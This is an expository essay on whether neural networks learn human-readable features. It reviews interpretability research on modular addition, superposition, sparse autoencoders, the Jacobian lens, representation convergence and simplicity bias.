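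The last step gives each possible answer *c* a score of cos(30°(a + b − c)) and picks the answer with the highest score. Here, 2 o'clock scores 1, 1 o'clock and 3 o'clock each score 0.87, and 8 o'clock, on the opposite side of the dial from 2 o'clock, scores −1.

With 113 numbers on a single circle, the right answer would score 1 and its neighbours 0.998, which is a very small margin. The network therefore used five circles. As a number goes from 0 to 113, its position goes around them 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times respectively. The score is

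score(c) = Σₖ αₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

where *k* is the number of turns and αₖ is the weight of that circle. All five cosines equal 1 only at the right answer. If the weights are all 1, the right answer scores 5 and its neighbours score −1.97.

As evidence for this account, Nanda and colleagues found that the formula explained 95 per cent of the variation in the network's output scores. Replacing those scores with the formula's reduced the error on new pairs. When they removed the five frequencies from the network, its accuracy fell to chance, but removing all the others slightly improved its performance.

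Each feature in this network is a simple wave, but its values look irregular to someone who doesn't suspect one. For the numbers 0 to 5, the cosine for the circle with 42 turns is 1, −0.69, −0.04, 0.75, −1.00 and 0.63. A person might guess that the feature picks out even numbers or large numbers, but neither fits. A Fourier transform, which splits a list of values into waves, would reveal a single frequency to someone who knew to look for waves. The ordinary rule for adding modulo 113 is shorter than the description in terms of waves, but it would not help anyone predict the network's features.

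Even on this task, different networks don't always learn the same method. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that a common abstract algorithm underlies these methods, but also describes earlier work in which changing the training settings produced a qualitatively different mechanism. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) attributes the emergence of the waves to a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which lucky starting weights determine what training strengthens.

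### How language models add

Language models also represent numbers with waves. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters add two numbers below 100. They found that the models represented each number by its positions on several circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers, and its position along a line. Some of these features match familiar properties. For example, the circle that repeats every 2 numbers separates odd from even, and the one that repeats every 10 gives the last digit.

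To test the description, they gave one of the models, GPT-J, a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced its internal state for that number with the state their nine-term formula produced for the right number. This raised the right answer's score by 7.21 on average, compared with 8.34 when they used the model's own state for the right number. But on three of five other tasks, including multiplying by 1.5, the formula did worse than a general statistical summary with the same number of terms. The circles and the line therefore describe well what the model uses for addition, but probably not everything it represents about numbers.

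A feature that looks readable can also mislead people about the method a model uses. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B answers "What month is six months after August?" by treating August as 8, adding 6 to get 14, and converting 14 to February. The addition uses circles that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers, as for ordinary sums, rather than one that repeats every 12. Because language models represent the months as points on a circle, it would be natural to guess that the model finds the answer by moving halfway around that circle.

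Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant part of the model's internal state from questions about months into ordinary addition problems. In over 60 per cent of cases, the model then gave the expected sum, such as 14, or that sum plus 100. It never answered with a month. They traced the addition to 28 units, about 0.2 per cent of the units in one layer. When the model got a question such as "twenty months after October" wrong, the copied state still often produced the right sum, 30, so the mistake was probably in converting the sum to a month.

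Researchers disagree about whether language models follow a single method. Nikankin and colleagues argue that they do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of partial rules spread over many units. If so, each rule may be easy to state while the whole collection is too long to be useful, the same problem as with many small terms. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) supports the view that good number features don't guarantee a general method. In a small Llama model trained further on arithmetic, the last digits of the two numbers were easy to recover from the internal state, but the last digit of their sum was almost absent. Even when the representation improved, accuracy still collapsed on longer numbers.

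Other findings are more favourable to the wave account. *Close enough?* (2026) describes how Štefánik and colleagues could predict the accuracy of a model's arithmetic from how closely its representation of the answer followed the expected waves. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) finds waves in the number representations of many language models. But whether those waves are arranged so that a simple readout can separate the numbers depends on the training data, architecture, optimiser and how the model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words).

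### Several features in the same units

Looking at one unit at a time shows what a network has learned only if each unit represents one feature. But a layer can represent more features than it has units if the features share units, which researchers call superposition.

For example, three features can share two units:

| Active feature | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
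| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

A later unit can detect A by multiplying the two values by A's row in the table and adding the products. The result is 1 if only A is active and −0.5 if only B or only C is active, and a ReLU turns the negative result into 0. The same method works for B and C. If A and B are active together, the result for each is only 0.5, but this seldom matters if the features are rare. If each feature is active on 1 per cent of inputs, independently of the others, only about 1 per cent of the inputs that activate any of them activate more than one.

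All three features may be simple, but neither unit has a simple description. Unit 1 goes up for A and down for B and C, and unit 2 goes up for B and down for C. In a real network, thousands of units may share a much larger number of features, so the inputs that activate one unit can seem to have nothing in common. Under the hypothesis, as Gao and colleagues describe it, an ordinary network approximates a much larger network in which the features are separate.

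The usual tool for separating them is a sparse autoencoder, which learns a "dictionary" of directions and represents each internal state *x* as a combination of a few. One common version minimises

‖x − Σ aᵢdᵢ‖² + λ Σ |aᵢ|

where dᵢ is a direction in the dictionary, aᵢ (which cannot be negative) is how strongly it is active, and λ sets the penalty for activity. The first term measures what the combination fails to reproduce. In the example, a good dictionary would contain the three rows of the table as its directions, and each would correspond to one feature.

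In real networks, nobody has a list of the true features to check a dictionary against, and two dictionaries for the same network can differ widely. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained large dictionaries on the same layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting weights. Only about 30 per cent of the features were the same. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues found that classifiers built on dictionary features didn't consistently do better than simpler ones built directly on the network's internal states. Dictionaries can find directions that people can label, but the labels may describe only one of many possible ways to divide up the network's state.

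The form of the dictionary also limits what it can recover. A circle of months takes two dimensions, so a method limited to single directions may split it into several features, such as one for spring and another for autumn. Each would have a sensible label, but someone reading the labels one by one might not realise that the months form a circle. Gao and colleagues warn more generally that circuits built from dictionary features may partly reflect the abstractions the researchers chose.

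### No existing word

A feature can be separate from all others even if people have no name for it. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess only by playing against itself. They searched its internal states for directions that represented concepts, and kept those that seemed absent from human play and that another network could learn from examples.

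Four leading grandmasters then tried to solve chess positions that illustrated these concepts. They studied AlphaZero's moves in some positions and tried again on new ones. All four did better the second time. They had no definition to memorise, so they must have learned from the examples, though four players are too few to show how much of the improvement came from the concepts rather than practice.

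The lack of a word can therefore be a temporary obstacle. Once people recognise a concept, they can name it and use the name in further descriptions, as they do with "prime number". But the researchers had already discarded concepts that another network couldn't learn from examples, and the participants were among the best players in the world. The result doesn't show what share of a network's unnamed features people could learn, or that the grandmasters could have described what they learned well enough for someone else to use it.

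### Complexity and importance

Even if many features are hard to read, the ones that matter most might be simple. Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024) examined 10,000 features of an image network in *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*. They counted a feature as complex if extracting it from the image took a lot of processing. Simple features dominated early in training, and more complex ones appeared gradually. Complex features tended to matter less to the network's final answers. During training, important features became available in earlier layers, where later layers could build on them.

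Measuring a feature's simplicity by the processing needed to compute it is consistent with the evidence that networks learn simple functions first. By this measure, however, an irregular weighted sum of pixels is very simple, because a single layer can compute it. The features that matter most may therefore still be hard to describe.

### Codes that two networks invent

Networks that train together can also develop codes that only they can use. In *Interpretable and Pedagogical Examples*, Milli, Abbeel and Mordatch (2017) trained a "teacher" network to choose examples from which a "student" network had to guess a concept. When the two trained jointly, the student learned to guess correctly, but the examples made no sense to people. Joint training only requires the two networks to use the same code, so the teacher could use a picture of a giraffe to stand for "dog" as long as the student learned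 to interpret it that way.

The researchers then trained the student first, on random examples of each concept, and afterwards trained the teacher to choose examples for this student. The student already treated examples as members of the concept, so the teacher could no longer use an arbitrary code. To teach a rectangle, for instance, the teacher learned to show two points near opposite corners.

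In another task, the images varied in size, colour, shape and border. A good way to teach "red" is to show two objects that share only their colour, such as a large red square without a border and a small red circle with a border. With the new order of training, 87 per cent of the teacher's choices shared only the required properties, compared with 36 per cent for random examples and 0 per cent after joint training.

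The new examples helped people only a little. Those who saw the teacher's examples classified 76 per cent of new images correctly, compared with 71 per cent for those who saw random ones. In a harder task, where a line belonged to a concept if its length was close to either of two values, people learned 18 per cent of the concepts from the teacher's examples and 8 per cent from random ones. Milli and colleagues suggest that people had expectations that didn't match how the student network learned. People gave too much weight to colour in the first task, and many seemed to assume a single typical length in the second. The study never showed people the jointly trained examples, so the claim that those are unreadable depends on comparing them with strategies that the researchers found intuitive.

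### Training with few connections

The loss in ordinary training measures only how wrong the answers are, not how readable the features are. The loss in the teaching experiment had no term for readability either, but changing the order of training still made the examples easier to understand. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried a more general change. They trained transformers on Python code and, after each update, kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was not zero.

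With so few connections, a unit can combine only a few inputs, and spreading a concept over many units uses up many of the connections available. The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could while keeping its performance at a set level. The remaining circuits were about one sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

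The circuit for quotation marks had 12 nodes and 9 connections. One unit detected any opening quotation mark, another distinguished single from double, and an attention step copied this information to the end of the string. Another circuit determined whether the model closed a list with one bracket or two. It averaged a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text and compared the result with a threshold.

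The researchers could also use their description of the second circuit to predict mistakes they hadn't yet seen, which is a demanding test of readability. If the circuit takes an average, a very long list should dilute the signal until the model fails to detect that the list is nested. The model did make this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights in such models could be explained individually, which was not true of ordinary models.

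The sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Making a model sparser at a fixed size makes it easier to read but worsens its predictions. Larger models improve this trade-off, but the researchers had difficulty keeping the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They expect that sparse models will probably never match the most capable models.

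The evidence that these circuits are readable is also limited. The researchers fully interpreted circuits for only three tasks, which they chose because they seemed simple, and each circuit took a researcher about a day. In circuits for harder tasks, concepts were still partly spread over several nodes that also did other things. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit's small size is only a proxy for whether people can understand it, and that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description. Training can favour readable features, but so far only on simple tasks and with a large loss of efficiency.

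### Representations that a model can put into words

Language models might face some pressure toward readable features even in ordinary training, because their outputs are words. In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic published evidence that some of a model's internal representations are closely tied to words that it could produce later. The study, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, uses a method called the Jacobian lens. It measures how a small change in the internal state *h* at one layer would affect the final layer, at the same position in the text and at later ones. It then averages this effect over 1,000 prompts:

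J = average of ∂h_final/∂h

Multiplying an internal state by J, and then by the matrix the model uses to score possible next tokens, gives a ranked list of words that the state tends to make more likely. The averaging helps pick out words the model could use in many contexts, even if it doesn't use them in the current one.

For example, one prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 questions of this kind, such replacements produced the expected new answer 54 per cent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent in the larger Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. When a replacement worked, researchers could use the word to predict what the feature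 would do, as well as to label it.

About 25 of these representations were typically active at once, and together they never accounted for more than 10 per cent of the variation in the internal state. Yet they had a disproportionate effect on what the models could report. The researchers split each concept's representation into a part that the lens could express in words and a remainder, which contained about 93 per cent of the variation. They then asked a model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and tried to switch its choice to another item by replacing one of the two parts. The new item entered the model's top five answers in 59 per cent of trials when they replaced the first part, and in 5 per cent when they replaced the remainder.

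Much of what the models do doesn't depend on the part that the lens can read. When asked for a famous author in the language of a Spanish passage, a model answered Gabriel García Márquez. After the researchers replaced the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French", it answered Victor Hugo. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked, so the information it used for that must have been somewhere else. Similarly, removing the ten most active word directions at each position hardly affected tasks such as judging whether a text was positive or negative, but it could reduce accuracy on questions with an unstated intermediate step to almost zero.

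The researchers also compared the word directions with features from sparse autoencoders. Only a small fraction of these features aligned with the word directions. The rest mostly represented low-level syntax and similar bookkeeping. It may be possible to describe those features, but the lens doesn't express them as a word.

These results count against the claim that ordinary training never produces readable features, but they don't establish why such features form. The method is designed to look for words, so it's unsurprising that it finds some. The replacements are better evidence because they changed the models' answers in specific and predictable ways. Still, a list of words doesn't fully describe a feature. The lens covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and the researchers consider it approximate and incomplete. Seeing a word such as "fruit" at the top of the list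 also doesn't tell a person exactly when the feature will be active.

A later paper, *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and Liu, 2026), shows that the lens favours features whose effects stay coherent as they pass through the network. It takes no position on whether these features form a "workspace" like the one some neuroscientists propose for the brain. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* says that the workspace hypothesis made useful predictions about the method, but warns against reading too much into explanations that researchers form after seeing the results. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports an unsuccessful attempt on a much older and smaller model, so the method may not work on every model.

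## Whether a bias toward simplicity makes readable features likely

Researchers have found readable features in some networks and features that nobody can describe in others. These examples don't show which kind to expect in a network that nobody has examined yet. Some researchers think that simplicity bias gives a reason to expect readable ones. Their reasoning has four steps:

- Training favours simple functions.
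- A simple function that predicts well must reflect real structure in the world.
- Human concepts reflect the same structure.
- The features a network learns should therefore resemble human concepts.

### The optimistic argument in three versions

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, defends the step about human concepts, which he calls the natural abstraction hypothesis. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, but to predict how it will affect something a metre away, you mostly need its temperature and pressure. Wentworth expects that in most physical systems, only a short summary of the detail matters at a distance. He proposes that everyday human concepts are summaries of this kind, and that very different learners will arrive at roughly the same ones. On this view, a network doesn't need a human-like bias to learn what a tree is, because few other ways of summarising a tree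 help with prediction.

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that as networks improve, they represent data in increasingly similar ways and approach a shared statistical model of the world. They give three reasons. First, few representations work for many tasks, so training on more tasks leaves fewer options. Second, larger networks can come closer to the best representation, if one exists. Third, they expect simplicity bias to be stronger in larger networks and to steer them towards the same simple solutions.

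They derive a version of the claim for an idealised world. A network sees pairs of observations and learns to distinguish those that occurred close together in time from random pairs. The similarity that it ends up assigning to observations *a* and *b* is, up to a constant,

log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ]

where P(a, b) is the probability that they occur together. If seeing *b* makes *a* twice as likely, the similarity is log 2, and if the two are unrelated, it is 0. Only the frequencies matter, so a network trained on pictures and one trained on text should reach the same similarities, provided that each event has exactly one picture and one description. Real data don't meet this condition. Huh and colleagues point out that no picture conveys the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech".

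Researchers estimated the similarities between colours in two ways, from which colours occur together in photographs and from the representations of language models. Both methods gave roughly the same arrangement of colours as human judgements do.

Furman argues in *Deep learning as program synthesis* (2026) that deep learning works because it resembles a search for short programs. Furman uses "program" to mean a solution built from simple pieces that each use only a few inputs. One example is InceptionV1, an image network whose car detector combines detectors for wheels, windows and car bodies. The network also reuses its detectors for edges and curves to recognise many other objects.

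Furman uses the same idea to explain a result that Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues published in 2017. They trained an image network on real labels, and it did well on new photographs, but the same network could also memorise randomly assigned labels. In Furman's account, training can find a short program that produces the real labels, but no such program exists for random labels, so the network has to store them as a long list.

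Furman acknowledges that nobody has defined what counts as a program in a space of continuous weights, where one method can change gradually into another with no clear boundary between them. Furman also notes that in the modular-addition experiments, a penalty on large weights drove the switch from memorising to the general method. That example therefore doesn't show that gradient descent prefers short programs without such a penalty.

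One objection is that most networks look like a mess inside. Furman answers with a study by Jonas and Kording (2017), which used neuroscience methods on the chip of an early Atari games console. Disabling single transistors revealed little about the games, even though the chip was running programs. Networks may likewise run programs in an "instruction set" that is alien to us. This answer is reasonable, but it also weakens the case for readable features, because a network could then run a short program that people can't read.

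### Testing the premises

The evidence supports the premise that training favours simple functions, if "simple" means easy to compress or insensitive to small changes. The strength of this bias depends on the network's design, its starting weights and the optimiser.

A counting argument supports the premise that simple functions that predict well reflect real structure. Fewer than 2^(K+1) rules have descriptions of at most K bits. Multiplying this number by the chance that a rule with an error rate of ε fits *m* random examples gives an upper limit on the chance that any such wrong rule fits them all:

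2^(K+1) × (1 − ε)ᵐ

With 709 examples, there is less than a 1 per cent chance that any rule of up to 100 bits fits them all by luck while being wrong at least a tenth of the time.

However, a function that predicts accurately may be detecting the water behind the gulls rather than the gulls themselves. The calculation also works in any language chosen independently of the examples, including Neth's "gruesome" language. Accurate prediction is therefore evidence that a function is short in some language, but not that it's short in one that people use.

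The premise about human concepts is the weakest. People's concepts reflect real structure but leave much of it out. For example, Ilyas and colleagues studied faint image patterns that are real regularities, though people don't perceive them. Different networks can learn the same patterns.

Someone who believes in natural abstractions could answer that such patterns disappear under tiny changes, so they aren't summaries that matter at a distance. That may explain why people ignore them. But ordinary training rewards a network for using any pattern that predicts the labels, however fragile.

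### Evidence on convergence

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that could do more tasks had more similar representations. They also compared vision models with language models, using 1,024 pictures and their captions. For each picture, they found its ten nearest neighbours in the vision model's representation and counted how many were also among the ten nearest neighbours of its caption in the language model's. The overlap rose with the language model's ability, but only to 0.16 out of a possible 1. That is an average of 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten, compared with about 0.1 expected by chance.

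Other similarity measures can be high even when the representations are unrelated. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) lists how similar each network's representations are for every pair of inputs, then scores how well the two lists match, from 0 to 1. For unrelated Gaussian noise with as many dimensions as there are inputs, the score is about 0.5, and with eight times as many dimensions it is about 0.89. Researchers also usually report the best match between any two layers, which gives deeper networks more chances to score highly by luck.

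In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) corrected for both problems. They repeatedly shuffled the captions so they no longer matched the pictures, recalculated the scores each time, and counted only similarity above what shuffled data usually produce. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. They conclude that networks converge on which inputs are close to each other, but not on how far apart those inputs are.

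In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) dispute part of this. They show that correcting the best score over many layers can itself remove a trend. For one family of language models, the correction turned a trend of 0.68 into −0.85, and they could predict the drop from the features of single models. When they compared fixed layers in the middle or at the end of the networks, the corrected trend kept its original direction. They consider convergence on distances an open question.

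*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) argues that networks also share larger-scale structure, which it measures by joining all the inputs with the shortest possible set of links. Shi and colleagues found that about 88 per cent of the links two networks shared joined an input to its nearest neighbour, so this measure adds little to the earlier one.

In a 2026 study by Koepke and colleagues, the overlap collapsed on larger sets of inputs. The ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 pictures are the closest 1 per cent, but among 100,000 they are the closest 0.01 per cent, so matching them requires much finer agreement. When the number of neighbours grew with the set, the overlap stayed nearly stable. Networks therefore seem to agree more about broad groupings than about fine distinctions.

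Some of the similarity between networks doesn't come from learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports an average CKA of 0.864 between untrained language models but only 0.612 between trained ones, and attributes much of the similarity to shared architecture. This can't easily explain agreement between vision and language models, which receive different inputs.

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) also notes that researchers have reached no consensus about what the networks are converging on. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a philosophical difficulty called the disjunction problem. Suppose a feature is active for horses and also for cows seen in the dark. It might represent horses and sometimes activate for cows by mistake, or it might represent "a horse, or a cow in the dark". Correlations between networks can't show which is correct,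 since both networks could have the same feature. But someone who labelled it "horse" would wrongly predict that it stays inactive for cows in the dark.

Even perfect convergence by these measures would not make individual features readable. Suppose one network has a unit for "red" and another for "large", each with the value +1 or −1. A second network has units with the values (red + large)/√2 and (red − large)/√2. The distances and similarities between objects are the same in both networks, so CKA and shared neighbours would both give a perfect score, even though no unit in the second network corresponds to a single property.

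Dravid and colleagues (2023), cited by Huh and colleagues, provide stronger evidence on this point. They found individual units that respond to the same patterns in a range of vision models. But when Paulo and Belrose trained dictionaries on a single layer of one language model, the dictionaries mostly contained different features from each other.

### The argument that the rankings will differ

The opposing argument starts from the definition of simplicity:

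- Simplicity is relative to a language.
- A network's architecture and optimiser determine its language.
- Words, perception and prior knowledge make up a person's language.
- People and networks may therefore rank rules differently wherever the data leave a choice.

The invariance theorem limits how much two universal languages can disagree, but the limit can be larger than the differences between the rules in question. To give a network's "language" an exact meaning, let P(f) be the probability that training from random starting weights ends at function *f* when nothing in the data favours one function over another, and define

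L(f) = −log₂ P(f)

Each halving of the probability adds one bit to the length. These lengths depend on the network's architecture, so the parity of 40 bits has a shorter length for an LSTM than for a transformer. A person's "lengths" depend on experience, such as having learned what a prime number is.

If two rules, *f* and *g*, fit all the examples and training follows these probabilities, the network is 2^(L(g) − L(f)) times as likely to learn *f* as *g*. More examples that fit both rules don't change this ratio. An example on which the rules disagree rules out one of them, but such examples may be rare. If the rules disagree in one case in 1,000, there is a 37 per cent chance that 1,000 random examples include none of these cases. If they disagree only in situations that never occur in training, more data of the same kind cannot distinguish between them.

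This reasoning is valid, but it establishes only that the rankings *may* differ. That is true of any two languages, including pairs whose rankings almost always agree. When choosing among small rules, people and networks often start with the same one, so researchers have to measure how much their rankings differ.

### How much two successful learners must share

A common reply is that people and networks both generalise well, which would be impossible unless they shared a great deal of bias. The experiments with 128 objects give an idea of how much. After a learner has seen 64 of the answers, 2⁶⁴ rules still fit. Suppose a person and a network each get at least 61 of the other 64 objects right. Only 43,745 rules do that well, or about one in 4 × 10¹⁴ of those that fit. Specifying all the unseen answers takes 64 bits, and the two learners must share about 49 of those bits.

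So the reply is right that the shared part is large, but that part may consist mostly of general preferences, such as giving similar objects the same answer. The remaining 15 bits allow over 40,000 rules, and the three permitted mistakes could all fall on the same kind of object. The calculation also covers only objects like those on which both learners did well. For example, a network and a birdwatcher could agree on nearly every photograph taken near water but disagree on most of those taken in car parks.

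Two learners can agree on the answers but reach them in different ways. A network that adds modulo 113 gives the same answer as a schoolchild for every pair of numbers, but its internal features are waves, which the child has never learned about. Good generalisation by both learners is therefore strong evidence that they compute similar functions on ordinary inputs, but much weaker evidence that people can read the network's features.

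### Olah's conjecture

Readability might also change as networks become more capable. Hubinger (2019), in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, reports a conjecture about this by Olah, who then led OpenAI's interpretability team. Hubinger warns that the post is an interpretation and may not reflect what Olah believes.

According to the conjecture, very simple models such as linear regression are easy to read. Somewhat more capable models are harder to read because they lack the capacity to represent the concepts they need and use confused approximations instead. With more capacity, the concepts become clearer, and readability rises until models reach about human level. After that, the concepts stay clear but become less and less like human ones, so readability falls again.

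The post's evidence for the rise is that InceptionV1 is easier to interpret than AlexNet, an older and weaker image network. Two networks can't establish a trend, especially when they also differ in design. Linear regression, at the start of the curve, is easy to read when it has five inputs with familiar names, but not when its inputs are thousands of pixels.

Later evidence on the rise is mixed. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested how well people could predict which images activate individual units in nine vision models. Larger models and larger training sets brought no improvement, and none was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1). This counts against the conjecture, at least for single units, though a defender could say the concepts had become clearer but were spread over more units.

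The Anthropic study of word-like representations gives more support to the idea that a bias toward simplicity makes readable features likely, because replacing one concept with another had the expected effect more often in the two larger models than in the smallest. But the study covers only three models from one company, and the effect may have been more common in the larger models only because they are better at answering the questions.

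AlphaZero, which plays chess better than any person, provides some evidence about the final fall in readability. Its unfamiliar concepts fit the conjecture, but the grandmasters' progress with them suggests that people can sometimes learn such concepts. Hubinger suggests that readability may fall because the person reading the model has no help. With help from AI systems, readability might level off or keep rising.

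### Whether training could have produced it

If networks and people rank rules differently, the simplicity of a proposed explanation is not enough reason to believe it. By Bayes' rule,

P(explanation | evidence) ∝ P(evidence | explanation) × P(explanation)

The last term should be the probability that training would produce the proposed mechanism. People often unknowingly substitute how simple the mechanism seems to them.

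Suppose a network trained on 40-bit strings, each containing one or two 1s, answers "yes" when there is exactly one. It could do this by adding up the bits, using 40 slightly different weights between 0.9 and 1.1, and answering "yes" if the total is below 1.5. Someone who looks at the examples might instead conclude that the network checks whether the number of 1s is odd, which is a short explanation that also fits every example.

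The weighted sum takes much longer to write out than parity, but gradient descent is far more likely to learn the weighted sum. It learns weighted sums readily and, from Gaussian starting weights, rarely finds the parity of many bits. A string with three ones would test which rule the network had learned, because parity gives "yes", while the weighted sum is at least 2.7 and gives "no".

The opposite mistake is to reject a method because it looks elaborate. Experiments support the wave method as the explanation of how networks learn addition modulo 113, even though it seems needlessly complicated next to the ordinary rule. The wave method uses only smoothly varying quantities, while the ordinary rule needs an abrupt jump between totals of 112 and 113. Furman adds that networks trained on other operations with a similar algebraic structure learn related methods.

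Researchers can estimate how plausible a mechanism is by training many copies of a network from different starting weights and counting how often the mechanism appears. They can also train a network on data that only the proposed rule fits and see whether the network learns that rule. The results apply only to the setup tested, since a network with a different design or different starting weights may well learn parity.

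Direct evidence can also outweigh a low starting probability. Suppose the odds against an explanation of a network's mechanism are 1,000 to 1, and researchers change the network in a way that has the predicted effect 90 per cent of the time if the explanation is right and 1 per cent if it's wrong. Each independent success multiplies the odds in the explanation's favour by 90, so two successes multiply them by 8,100 and make it about eight times as likely to be right as wrong.

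### How much has proved simple so far

Researchers who have looked inside neural networks disagree about how much of the networks' computation is simple for people. Hubinger describes Olah as believing that, with enough effort, people could translate a whole network into code they can understand, though it might be as long as the Linux kernel, which has tens of millions of lines. A person could read any part of that code but could never keep it all in mind, so even this optimistic view doesn't imply that the network as a whole is simple.

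Furman writes that where researchers "manage to look carefully", they tend to find something mechanistic. But Furman adds that clean and complete results are very rare, and that work on real language models typically explains only a small portion of the network. Others who do this work say they have not found short descriptions in ordinary language for most of what a model uses its weights for, though they allow that shorter explanations may exist.

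The published successes can't settle the disagreement, because researchers usually choose tasks they expect to be simple, as Gao and colleagues did. A better measure would be how much of a model's performance someone could reproduce from a written explanation of a given length. If a 200-page manual were enough to reproduce most of what a language model can do, most of the model's computation would be simple by human standards. If each small improvement in performance took thousands more pages, the readable circuits found so far would be exceptions.
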